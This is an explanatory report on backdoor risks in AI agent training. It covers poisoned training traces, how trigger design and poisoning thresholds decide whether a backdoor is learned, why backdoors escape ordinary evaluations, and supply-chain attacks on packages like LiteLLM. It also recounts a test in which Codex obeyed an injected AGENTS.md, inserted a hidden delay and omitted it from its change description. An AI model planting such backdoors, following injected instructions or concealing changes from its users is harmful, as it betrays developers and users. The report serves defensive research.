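# Backdoor Risks in Simulated Environments and Construction Pipelines for AI Agents

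## How AI agents are built and what a backdoor is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions. In most current agents, a large language model reads a request, calls a tool such as a database lookup or a web browser, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. To build an agent, developers take a general-purpose model trained by somebody else, train it further on records of how the task should go, and often let it practise in a simulation of the environment where it will work. Outsiders supply many of these components, and anyone who alters one may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal appears. In an agent, the planted behaviour is an action, such as a file transfer or a change to an account, which makes it more dangerous than a wrong sentence in a chat window.

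An online shop might use an AI agent as a customer-service assistant. Customers write to it about returns, exchanges and late parcels, and it can look up and change their orders.

### The environment and its notation

The assistant works in an environment, which is whatever an agent acts in and gets observations from. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a small simulated shop, and much later research uses it. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders; fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database; and a written policy with rules such as "an order can only be exchanged after delivery". A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the assistant cannot see.

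Reinforcement learning theory describes such a setting as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, R, T, γ):

- **S** is the set of states. A state is the complete situation at one moment: here, the contents of the database and the conversation so far.
- **A** is the set of actions: here, tool calls and messages to the customer.
- **R** is the reward, a number that rates what the agent did. In τ-bench it comes at the end of the conversation. It is 1 if the final database matches the one that correct handling would leave and the assistant has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise.
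- **T** is the transition rule. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The shop's database follows ordinary program code, so the same call on the same data always has the same result. The customer's replies vary, because a language model samples them.
- **γ** is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

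A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of discounted rewards.

The assistant never sees the whole state, only the messages and what its tool calls have returned. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, therefore define an agent's environment as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent gets an observation o instead of the state and has to rely on its history. For a language-model agent, it is convenient to write π(a | o), where o is everything in the model's context at that step. Work on robots usually keeps π(a | s), since a simulator (software that imitates a real setting) can provide its state directly. According to Rathbun, Lin and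 colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, widely used robotics simulators only take in actions and return the next state, and the developer's own code computes the reward.

A trace records one task run as a list of observation-action pairs: (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ). When a customer wants to return a water bottle, o₁ is her opening message and a₁ is the agent's request for her email address. Then o₂ contains her answer, a₂ is a call to the lookup tool, and the trace continues until the return is recorded in the database.

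### From base model to tested agent

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how to build an assistant like this one. The process starts from a base model, in this case Qwen3 in sizes from 8 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download.

Developers next need traces. Paying people to produce them is expensive, so developers often record a strong model, the teacher, doing the task. Zhao and colleagues used three language models at once. One played the assistant, one played the customer, and one simulated the tools, answering calls with data from a small invented database. In other scenarios, real tool servers executed the calls. This produced about 2,000 traces from nine scenarios, and human experts and another model then checked the traces. Checking matters because even strong teachers produce flawed traces. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a research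 agent, describes repeated passages, malformed tool calls and calls to nonexistent tools in their output.

Keeping only successful runs is also common. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a teacher model ten times on each of 500 shop tasks and kept only the runs that earned the reward, which left 4,000 samples. Outsiders can rarely inspect such collections at large laboratories. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the technical reports of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and others describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents, but that the developers neither release the data nor explain in detail how they made it.

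Supervised fine-tuning then trains a model, the student, to reproduce the actions in the traces. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the student assigns to each recorded action aᵢ given the observation oᵢ, by minimising −Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ). Observations serve only as context. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which used 30,395 demonstrations, tool outputs stay in the student's input but do not count towards the error that training reduces. The student therefore learns what to do after reading a customer record, for example, rather than how to predict the record's contents. A backdoor is likewise a learned association between an observation and an action.

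In reinforcement learning the student acts for itself. Zhao and colleagues had it talk to a simulated customer and call tools on a working database, for at most 30 turns. A grader, the program or model that turns the result of a run into a reward, gave 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. The student tried each task eight times, and an algorithm named GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compared each run with the other seven:

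> advantage = (reward of this run − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight runs succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful runs score +1.73 and the failed runs −0.58, so the update makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards provide no signal for the update. The update credits each run as a whole, so an action that contributed nothing to a success becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

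Not every developer takes all of these steps. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that now answers live questions about a company's referral programme, and compares several ways of training it from the same 27-billion-parameter base model. An automatic judge flagged 68.6% of the base model's text answers as unsupported by the evidence or against the rules. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered teacher traces reduced this to 13.6%. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model reduced it to 8.6%, and this version went to customers. Tampering with the teacher's traces would therefore not have affected the deployed agent, but tampering with the base model, or with the old operator replies that the reward was based on, might have. Other pipelines combine both kinds of training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that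 its 8-billion-parameter model did best with fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning together.

Last, developers test the agent on held-out tasks and report its task success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Zhao and colleagues' largest model scored 67.3 on the retail tasks of τ-bench's successor and 28.3 on its telecom tasks, a harder domain left out of the reinforcement learning. Stoianov and colleagues tested their agent in an eight-day randomised trial with real customers. It closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the old scripted bot, and professional assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 segments they reviewed.

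### The backdoor

Suppose the shop's assistant has passed tests like these, but somebody has planted a habit in it. Whenever a customer's record contains a certain harmless-looking passage, the assistant sends the customer's details to an outside server, then carries on and completes the return. Boisvert and colleagues planted behaviour of this kind in agents for τ-bench, and they define a backdoor with a formula in two cases. With π′ for the policy of the finished agent and t for the trigger, the signal in the observations that activates the backdoor, it reads:

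> π′(o) = π†(o) if t is in o
>
> π′(o) = π⋆(o) otherwise

Here π† is the malicious policy and π⋆ is the normal one, which does what the user asked. The formula describes the agent's behaviour. Both policies come from a single set of weights, with no separate module that an inspector could find and delete. The formula is idealised, since a real backdoor may not activate every time the trigger is present.

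The attacker wants a high attack success rate and an unchanged task success rate. The attack success rate measures how often the agent does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent actually sends the data to the address the attacker chose. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, Rathbun and colleagues express the same aims in terms of actions and returns. In triggered states, the policy should choose the attacker's target action, or something close to it in continuous control. Without the trigger, its expected return should differ as little as possible from that of a cleanly trained policy. Papers on reinforcement learning agents often report the benign return, which is the reward earned without the trigger, where papers on language-model agents report task success.

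A backdoor that leaves task success unchanged passes ordinary performance tests because their tasks do not contain t. By the formula, π′ then behaves like π⋆, so the score is the same with or without a backdoor. Repeating the tests does not help. Yao and colleagues proposed running each task up to eight times and counting it only if every run succeeds. This measures reliability well, but eight runs without the trigger reveal no more about π† than one. Reviewing live conversations can also miss the trigger. If it appeared in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 722 would have less than a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker who controls the trigger can withhold it until the review is over.

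Even a test that happened to include the trigger could miss the theft. The τ-bench grader compares the final database with the correct one and checks what the assistant told the customer, and sending a copy of her details elsewhere changes neither. Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench, warn that a reward of 1 may not be enough to show that a conversation went properly. Fine-tuning on partly poisoned traces also still teaches the task, so the compromised agent scores better than its base model, which gives a developer less reason to look harder.

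### Injections, faults and "environment poisoning"

A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and pop-ups among the carriers. The attack requires no tampering with the agent's training and ends when the content is gone, whereas a backdoor is stored in the model's weights and is present in every copy. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses "trigger", which is also a backdoor term, for an image that a malicious user uploads to a shop or social network to steer other people's agents, with nothing planted during training. Injection can also create a backdoor if the teacher that collects the training traces obeys the hidden instructions. When a backdoor trigger looks like an instruction,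 comparing how often the model complies with the same text before and after the suspect training can distinguish the backdoor from an injection.

A backdoor differs from an unintended fault in that somebody chose its trigger and can produce it at will. Under an early version of their reward, Stoianov and colleagues' assistant almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. A small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections lowered the share of flagged answers from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the bonus raised it to 30.7%. The fault came from the reward design and benefited nobody, and the developers found it because it showed up on ordinary test questions. A fault that appears only on rare inputs would be much harder to distinguish from a backdoor by behaviour alone.

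*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses "environment poisoning" to mean jointly altering rewards and transition rules, while Boisvert and colleagues use it to mean placing instructions in a page or tool that make the teacher produce malicious traces. From here on, a poisoned environment is any environment that an attacker has altered so that runs in it produce training data that serves the attacker's goals. This covers both trace-collection poisoning and altered simulators.

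## Which parts of the pipeline outsiders can reach

To build the shop assistant, a developer might download a base model, buy traces, run a copy of the shop in a container (a bundle of software and settings that starts the same way on any machine), and hire experts to write down what a good answer looks like. Some outsiders supply these components. Others can change a component they don't own, as a seller does by writing a product description on a marketplace. The table lists both groups, along with the training step through which a change would reach the agent. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes many of the suppliers. Its figures on the trade are estimates.

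| Component | Usual supplier | Who can alter it | Training step that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A laboratory that publishes an open model, such as Qwen3 | The laboratory's staff; anyone who republishes a modified copy; an intruder in the account that hosts the files | All later training starts from them |
| Purchased traces | Data companies and their contractors | The seller's staff and contractors; whoever runs the teacher; an intruder at the seller | Supervised fine-tuning |
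| Live websites | Companies with no part in the training | The site's owner, advertisers and sellers; anyone who can post a review | Trace collection; reinforcement learning, if the agent practises on the open web |
| Tool servers | Software companies, open-source authors, environment vendors | The server's author or operator; authors of the packages it uses | Trace collection; reinforcement learning |
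| Containers and packages | Public registries, which distribute the work of many independent authors | Package maintainers; anyone who holds their publishing credentials | Trace collection; reinforcement learning; the training programs themselves |
| Task sets | Vendors, contractors, automatic collection from GitHub | Task authors; authors of the collected code | Trace collection; reinforcement learning |
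| Simulated users | A language model with instructions from the developer or task author | The author of the instructions; the model's provider | Trace collection; reinforcement learning |
| Graders | The developer, a vendor, or contractors who write scoring rules | The same people; authors of any tests taken from public code | Filtering of traces; reinforcement learning |
| Simulators | Companies and open-source projects that publish physics engines | The engine's developers; authors of add-ons such as robot models | Reinforcement learning |

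Tool servers are the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls. HUD, a company that turns ordinary software into training environments, builds containers with two layers. The lower layer is the software itself, such as a spreadsheet or a browser. The upper layer is a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When the agent asks for a click, the server performs it in the software and returns the result. Everything the agent observes passes through this server, so whoever controls it can change what the agent sees without altering the spreadsheet, and someone who inspected only the spreadsheet would find nothing wrong.

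The last column of the table is a simplification, because developers reuse what their environments produce. HUD's system records each tool call and observation, and Kourabi and Patel write that these records feed into later training. They also write that a laboratory buys a copied website once, reuses it for later models, and feeds the logs of earlier runs into several stages of training. These stages include mid-training, in which a general model learns from large amounts of selected data before fine-tuning. An altered website could therefore influence models that did not exist when the laboratory bought it, although a few altered runs in a large body of data may have little effect.

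### The trade in training environments

Pre-training could use text that already existed on the internet, but reinforcement learning needs tasks that an agent can attempt and a grader can score, and somebody has to build most of them. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling such environments in January 2026. The simplest products are copies of websites. For example, a vendor hires programmers abroad to rebuild a food-delivery site, and the laboratory trains its agent to navigate the copy. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per website and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent, which would come to several million dollars. More elaborate products imitate Slack, Salesforce or Gmail. A laboratory can combine them, so that an agent receives a request for an extra feature over Slack while it is still writing the code.

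Figures for total spending are less reliable. In personal notes on the industry, tomwong001 repeats reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on an individual environment and hundreds of millions of dollars a year overall. The $20,000 and $1 million prices may differ only because the first is for a copied website and the second is for a full working environment.

Most vendors keep their code closed and deliver it under exclusive contracts. According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all of them are seed-stage companies with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A firm that small is unlikely to have much of a security team, and because the code is closed, the customer may be the only outsider who examines the product.

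The laboratories buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. In most domains it requires them to use particular sandbox frameworks (a sandbox is a closed-off place to run code), which the analysts think is because managing so many suppliers takes work. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more overall, and it is building its own team for human-made data. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams choose their own environments, mostly for coding and computer use. Accounts of the Chinese laboratories conflict. Kourabi and Patel think Surge, one of the larger data companies, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, but tomwong001 reports that Chinese laboratories find the vendors' quality poor and usually build their own environments.

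Laboratories often hire task writers through other companies, such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake. These contractors include doctors, lawyers, finance professionals and programmers, and they typically work for at least three months. They design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the reward, either as a strict test or as a rubric, which is a list of points a grader uses to judge an answer. Some also grade the model's answers. A single contractor can therefore decide both what the agent has to do and what counts as success.

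Laboratories act on worries about suppliers, at least when the worry is secrecy. Scale AI was one of their largest data contractors, with estimated revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several other laboratories largely stopped using it because Meta might have learned which data they wanted most. Such a supplier could also alter the data it delivers, which customers would find harder to notice than a change of ownership.

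Some environments are free. Prime Intellect open-sources its own and runs the Environments Hub, which it wants to be the one place developers go for reinforcement learning environments. Developers can read an open environment's code before using it, which they often cannot do with a vendor's product. However, a hub with many contributors also gives strangers a place to publish environments.

Public code is another free source, and here the suppliers may not know that they are suppliers. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, came about, and they expect that laboratories work in a similar way:

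1. The process starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 30,000 GitHub repositories.
2. A filter keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough, and that add or change tests.
3. A language model reads each project's installation files and writes a recipe for setting the project up in a container.
4. The container runs the tests. At least one must fail before the human author's fix, all the failing ones must pass after it, and no other test may break.

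This leaves 21,336 tasks, a little under 5% of the pull requests. The last step confirms that the fix and the tests belong together, but it does not check what else the project does during installation or what its dependencies do, so a repository with unwanted extra behaviour could pass. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train V3.2.

### The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM and the breach at Mercor

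In 2026 attackers repeatedly got malicious code into packages that AI developers use. The best-documented case is LiteLLM, an open-source Python program that lets other software call more than 100 language models in a common format. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, according to Wiz's own data. When a developer calls a teacher model through LiteLLM, every prompt and reply passes through it.

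The attackers began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its build process. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, they redirected version labels in a Trivy repository on GitHub to a malicious release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this exposed LiteLLM. The build system had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so it fetched whatever version was current. All build steps shared one environment, which permanently held the credentials for publishing new releases, so the scanner could read them even though it did not need them.

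The attackers used the stolen credentials to bypass LiteLLM's release process and upload two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, and describes malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, in the same campaign. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and says that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes.

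Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes using PyPI's download records. The number of organisations that received the malware will be much lower, because automated builds download packages repeatedly. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. A developer could therefore receive the malware without choosing LiteLLM. The company behind LiteLLM lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the programs that might have installed it as a dependency. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pins its dependencies.

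The malware searched infected machines for cloud credentials, server keys, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. A bug in the code exposed it. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and each time it started Python again, so copies multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk recounts how one user traced such a crash to the new package and published his findings. Without the bug, the packages might have stayed online for much longer.

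The extent of the theft became clearer in August, when Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A link means that the archive contained material connected to the domain's owner, but it does not prove that anyone used that material to enter the owner's systems.

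Mercor, which recruits experts, disclosed a breach in late March and told TechCrunch that an exploit linked to LiteLLM had affected it, according to Futurism. TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which referred to Slack messages and included videos that purportedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking with its contractors. New York Magazine reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Wired reported that Meta had paused all work with Mercor while it investigated, and contractors filed five lawsuits over their personal data.

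The Mercor breach is good evidence that outsiders can get into a company that supplies several laboratories at once. It is unclear whether the intruders could change Mercor's files as well as copy them. This matters for backdoors because someone who can edit a data supplier's files might alter a rubric, an expected solution or a recorded run before the customer receives it. The reports that Futurism collects are about data leaving Mercor. In the statement it quotes, Mercor's spokesperson promises a thorough investigation and direct communication with customers, and does not mention altered data.

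### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments for the separate steps and signed container images. In October an attacker sent a malicious release through the rebuilt process. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the sequence from LiteLLM's own analysis of 23 October:

- **27 May.** LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, a system on which it runs AI agents. The company quickly noticed and removed the file, and identified the key as one to revoke, but did not revoke it.
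- **10 October.** The attacker used the key to enter the platform and copied a GitHub access token. The platform held this token so that LiteLLM's agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried full rights over all its repositories. With it the attacker also obtained the tokens of two engineers.
- **21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 UTC.** The attacker changed the release process so that it took its code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.
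- **21 October, 11:39 UTC.** Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI, and container images followed seven minutes later. The attacker then deleted the records of the run.
- **21 October, 13:23 UTC.** PyPI quarantined the package, 77 minutes after a researcher at the company Upwind had reported it. The last malicious container images were gone by 14:20.

LiteLLM first said that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an exposed system, Help Net Security reported on 22 October. The later analysis replaced that explanation.

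LiteLLM's approval rule should have stopped this. Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, approves it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one for each role. LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature gave no protection in October, although in March it would have helped to expose a direct upload.

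The package was available for less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Pinning to an exact earlier version would again have kept the malware out, but this time the official container images contained it too. The malware looked for cloud credentials and the login files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to extract stored credentials and model settings from the databases of LiteLLM installations.

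About four and a half hours after the upload, someone was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz matched this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Attackers also targeted AI packages other than LiteLLM that year. In May, the security company Aikido found a campaign that used malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral AI's own software for connecting to its models.

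None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a backdoor planted in a production agent through its environment. LiteLLM's descriptions of the malware list stolen credentials and, in October, tools for running code remotely on infected machines. They do not mention altered training data or models. Some reports call the malware a backdoor in the older sense of the word, a hidden program that lets an intruder back into a computer.

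The stolen credentials could still be used to attack training. If one of the infected machines belonged to a team that trains agents, its keys might open the storage that holds the traces, container images or graders, and an attacker could then replace some of these without breaking in again. The attacker would need to know the team's data formats and training schedule, and any reward would come months later, if at all. Stolen cloud accounts are worth money at once, which may be why the known attackers went after them. Altered training data would also be harder for a victim to notice than an unexpected bill, so a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for ordinary theft.

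### A package that rewrites a coding agent's instructions

Malicious packages can also influence an agent directly. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which its security testers attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works on each task in a fresh container. Many projects include an AGENTS.md file that tells coding agents about the project's conventions, and Codex treats this file as trusted context.

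The testers wrote a small Go program that printed a greeting and depended on a library they had also written. They then asked Codex to change the wording of the greeting. When the library ran during the build, it checked whether it was inside a Codex container. If so, it replaced AGENTS.md with instructions to insert a five-minute delay into the program and to leave this out of the description of the change. Codex followed these instructions. On a developer's own computer, the library would only have returned the greeting, so a developer who tried it there would have had to read its source code to find the check, which was an ordinary line of code.

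NVIDIA acknowledges that its attack requires the ability to run code in the container, which already lets an attacker do harm there. According to the AI-generated summary that accompanies NVIDIA's post, OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is fair for harm inside the container, but in the test the harmful change would have left the container even though the agent had no internet access. The agent included the change in the pull request it wrote for its user, and a developer who trusted the agent's description would have merged it into the project.

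The attack was a prompt injection and left Codex's weights unchanged. But if a developer had recorded Codex's work in such containers and trained a student model on the traces, every trace would have contained the inserted delay as if it were part of the task.

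## Poisoned training traces and starting models

The most direct way to plant a backdoor in the shop's assistant is to write some of its training examples. An attacker could pose as a data company, or break into a real one, and mix altered examples into an otherwise clean collection. Boisvert and colleagues measured how many altered examples this takes for the shop assistant and for an agent that navigates websites. They also tested whether a backdoor in a downloaded starting model survives the developer's own training.

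### How altered traces create a trigger

An altered trace differs from an unaltered one only in the harmless-looking passage in the customer's record and the leak that follows it. The agent still completes the return, so a filter that keeps only successful runs would also keep the altered trace.

Fine-tuning handles the altered steps like all the others. If o† is an observation that contains the trigger and a† is the malicious action, the quantity that training minimises has two parts:

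> [−Σ log π(a | o), summed over clean steps] + [−Σ log π(a† | o†), summed over altered steps]

The clean steps train the student towards normal behaviour, and the altered steps train it towards a† when the trigger is present. The two kinds of step conflict only if the student treats o and o† alike. A student that distinguishes them can do well on both, and its behaviour then matches the two-case formula for a backdoor.

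The attacker therefore needs clean examples as well. Without them, the student might learn to send data away after reading any customer record, and the developer would soon notice. For the web agent, Boisvert and colleagues picked examples at random, kept the originals, and added a copy of each with a hidden element in the page and the malicious action in place of the correct one. The student was trained on both versions, and only the hidden element accounted for the change in action.

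A student model can reduce its training error substantially by learning the trigger. Suppose 4,000 traces each contain one moment when the agent has just read a customer record, and in 100 of them the record contains the trigger and the agent leaks the data. A student that ignores the trigger can do no better than assign the leak a probability of 2.5%, its overall frequency, in every trace. Its total error is then 100 × (−ln 0.025) + 3,900 × (−ln 0.975), or about 468. A student that uses the trigger can bring this close to zero. If n of N traces are altered, and n is much smaller than N, learning the trigger reduces the error by approximately n × (1 + ln(N/n)). The size of this reduction doesn't predict how soon the student will learn the trigger.

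The attacker has to know what observations look like and which actions the environment accepts, since a trace with an invalid action would only teach the student to produce errors. Boisvert and colleagues point out that this information is often public, because developers use standard frameworks, and that the attacker needs no access to the weights or training settings. The agent must also be able to do the harm. Boisvert and colleagues gave their web agent an extra action for contacting outside addresses, which they consider natural for such agents. Where a company blocks outgoing traffic, they suggest, an attacker could aim to have the agent delete data, change permissions, or send an email through an approved channel.

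### How many examples the attacker needs

For the shop, Boisvert and colleagues recorded their 4,000 successful traces with Qwen 2.5 72B as the teacher and GPT-4o as the customer. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen 2.5 models on these traces and tested them on 115 new retail tasks, running each task three times. For the web, they used a public collection of about 45,000 observation-action pairs and student models built on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested these models on 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents navigate websites. They varied the number of altered examples.

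| Setting | Altered examples | Share of the clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (τ-bench) | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop (τ-bench) | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Shop (τ-bench) | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Web (WebArena) | 225 | 0.5% | Smallest number with any effect |
| Web (WebArena) | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

In the shop, going from 80 to 100 traces turned an attack that almost never worked into one that almost always did. The calculation above does not predict such a jump, since the saving rises smoothly from about 390 to about 470. The jump may occur because the attack success rate counts only the actions the agent takes, not their probabilities. If the agent usually takes the action it gives the highest probability, the leak's probability can keep rising with no visible effect until it overtakes that of the normal action, after which the leak appears in nearly every run. A model that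 shows no malicious behaviour in a test may therefore be close to this threshold.

The two settings are hard to compare, because a shop example is a whole conversation and a web example is a single step. The thresholds would probably also change with the model, learning rate or number of passes over the data, so a developer could not assume that 40 altered traces are safe. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, needed only ten examples to make an open model reliably write code with a serious security flaw, in about an hour and for under $100. Writing flawed code may be easier to teach than leaking data in the middle of a long conversation.

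All of these amounts are small enough for one person to produce. In the shop experiment, a contractor who supplied 3% of the traces could have included enough poisoned ones.

Larger models offered no protection. With 200 altered shop traces, 5% of the clean data, Boisvert and colleagues found:

| Student model | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.0% | 33.0% |
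| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.7% | 52.3% |

The smallest model was the worst at the task and learned the backdoor least reliably, although it too reached 99.7% at a poisoning rate of 25%. Boisvert and colleagues also tested models on airline tasks, which were not part of the retail training. With the trigger present, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of these runs and the 3-billion-parameter model in 1%. A developer who reuses a poisoned retail assistant in another business could therefore carry the backdoor over, at least if the model generalises well.

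Boisvert and colleagues write that the compromised models consistently match cleanly trained ones on ordinary tasks, but their figures are a little less clear. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of the shop tasks after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poison, with an uncertainty of about 2.6 points on each figure. With 50% poison it completed 39.1%, so performance did not decline steadily as poisoning increased. A small loss is possible, but a developer who has bought the poisoned traces has no clean version to compare with, only the base model, which completed 22.6%.

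### Ordinary text makes a better trigger

Boisvert and colleagues compared two triggers of about 100 tokens each, one made of meaningful English text and the other of random-looking identifiers. At a 5% poisoning rate on the web task, the meaningful trigger worked in 98.2% of cases and the random one in 8.4%. When the poisoning rate was raised to 25%, the random trigger worked in 59.0% of cases, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

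One possible explanation is that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more examples to connect them with an action. Trigger length had no clear effect. A 500-token meaningful trigger worked slightly less often than the 100-token one at the lower poisoning rate, and equally often at the higher rate. With 500 random tokens, the attack succeeded in 0.6% of cases at the lower rate and 67.9% at the higher one.

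The strangest-looking triggers need the most poisoned data, so an attacker who wants to poison few examples does better with text that a reader would skim past. Searching the data for odd strings is therefore less likely to find triggers. However, the comparison covers only one kind of random text on one benchmark, and a short, rare word could behave differently from 100 tokens of identifiers.

### A number of documents or a share of the data?

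Each of these experiments kept the amount of clean data the same, so they cannot show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of traces (100) or a fixed share (2.5%). The two are equivalent for a small developer, but for a laboratory with a million traces, 2.5% would be 25,000, which is much harder to insert unnoticed than 100.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, distinguished between the two possibilities for language models in general. They looked mainly at pre-training, the first stage of a model's development, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for the best use of computing power, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion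 tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into each training set. They also varied the amount of clean text and used three random seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

Each altered document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity was more than 50 higher for text with the trigger than for text without it.

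With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was about the same even though these shares differ by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to what happens to the shop assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Each dataset had equal numbers of answered requests with the trigger and refused harmful requests without it, which again gave the model a clear contrast. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many altered examples the attack needed.

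The calculation for the shop traces helps to explain why. With 100 altered traces, learning the trigger reduces a student's error by about 470 if there are 4,000 traces in total and by about 930 if there are 400,000. More clean data does not make this reduction smaller, because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger and so provide little evidence against the association. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data they read. When many altered examples fell into the same training step, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

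The figure of 250 is limited evidence about agents because the planted behaviours were very simple. In pre-training, Souly and colleagues tested only gibberish and, in a smaller experiment with an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, a switch from English to German. They chose these behaviours because they could measure them without further training. A backdoored shop assistant has to notice the trigger in a long conversation, write a valid tool call, fill in the right customer's details, and then return to its task. Souly and colleagues leave backdoors in agents to future work, and do not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Boisvert and colleagues' thresholds of roughly 100 to 450 examples suggest that the number remains small for one kind of agent behaviour, but they apply to fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

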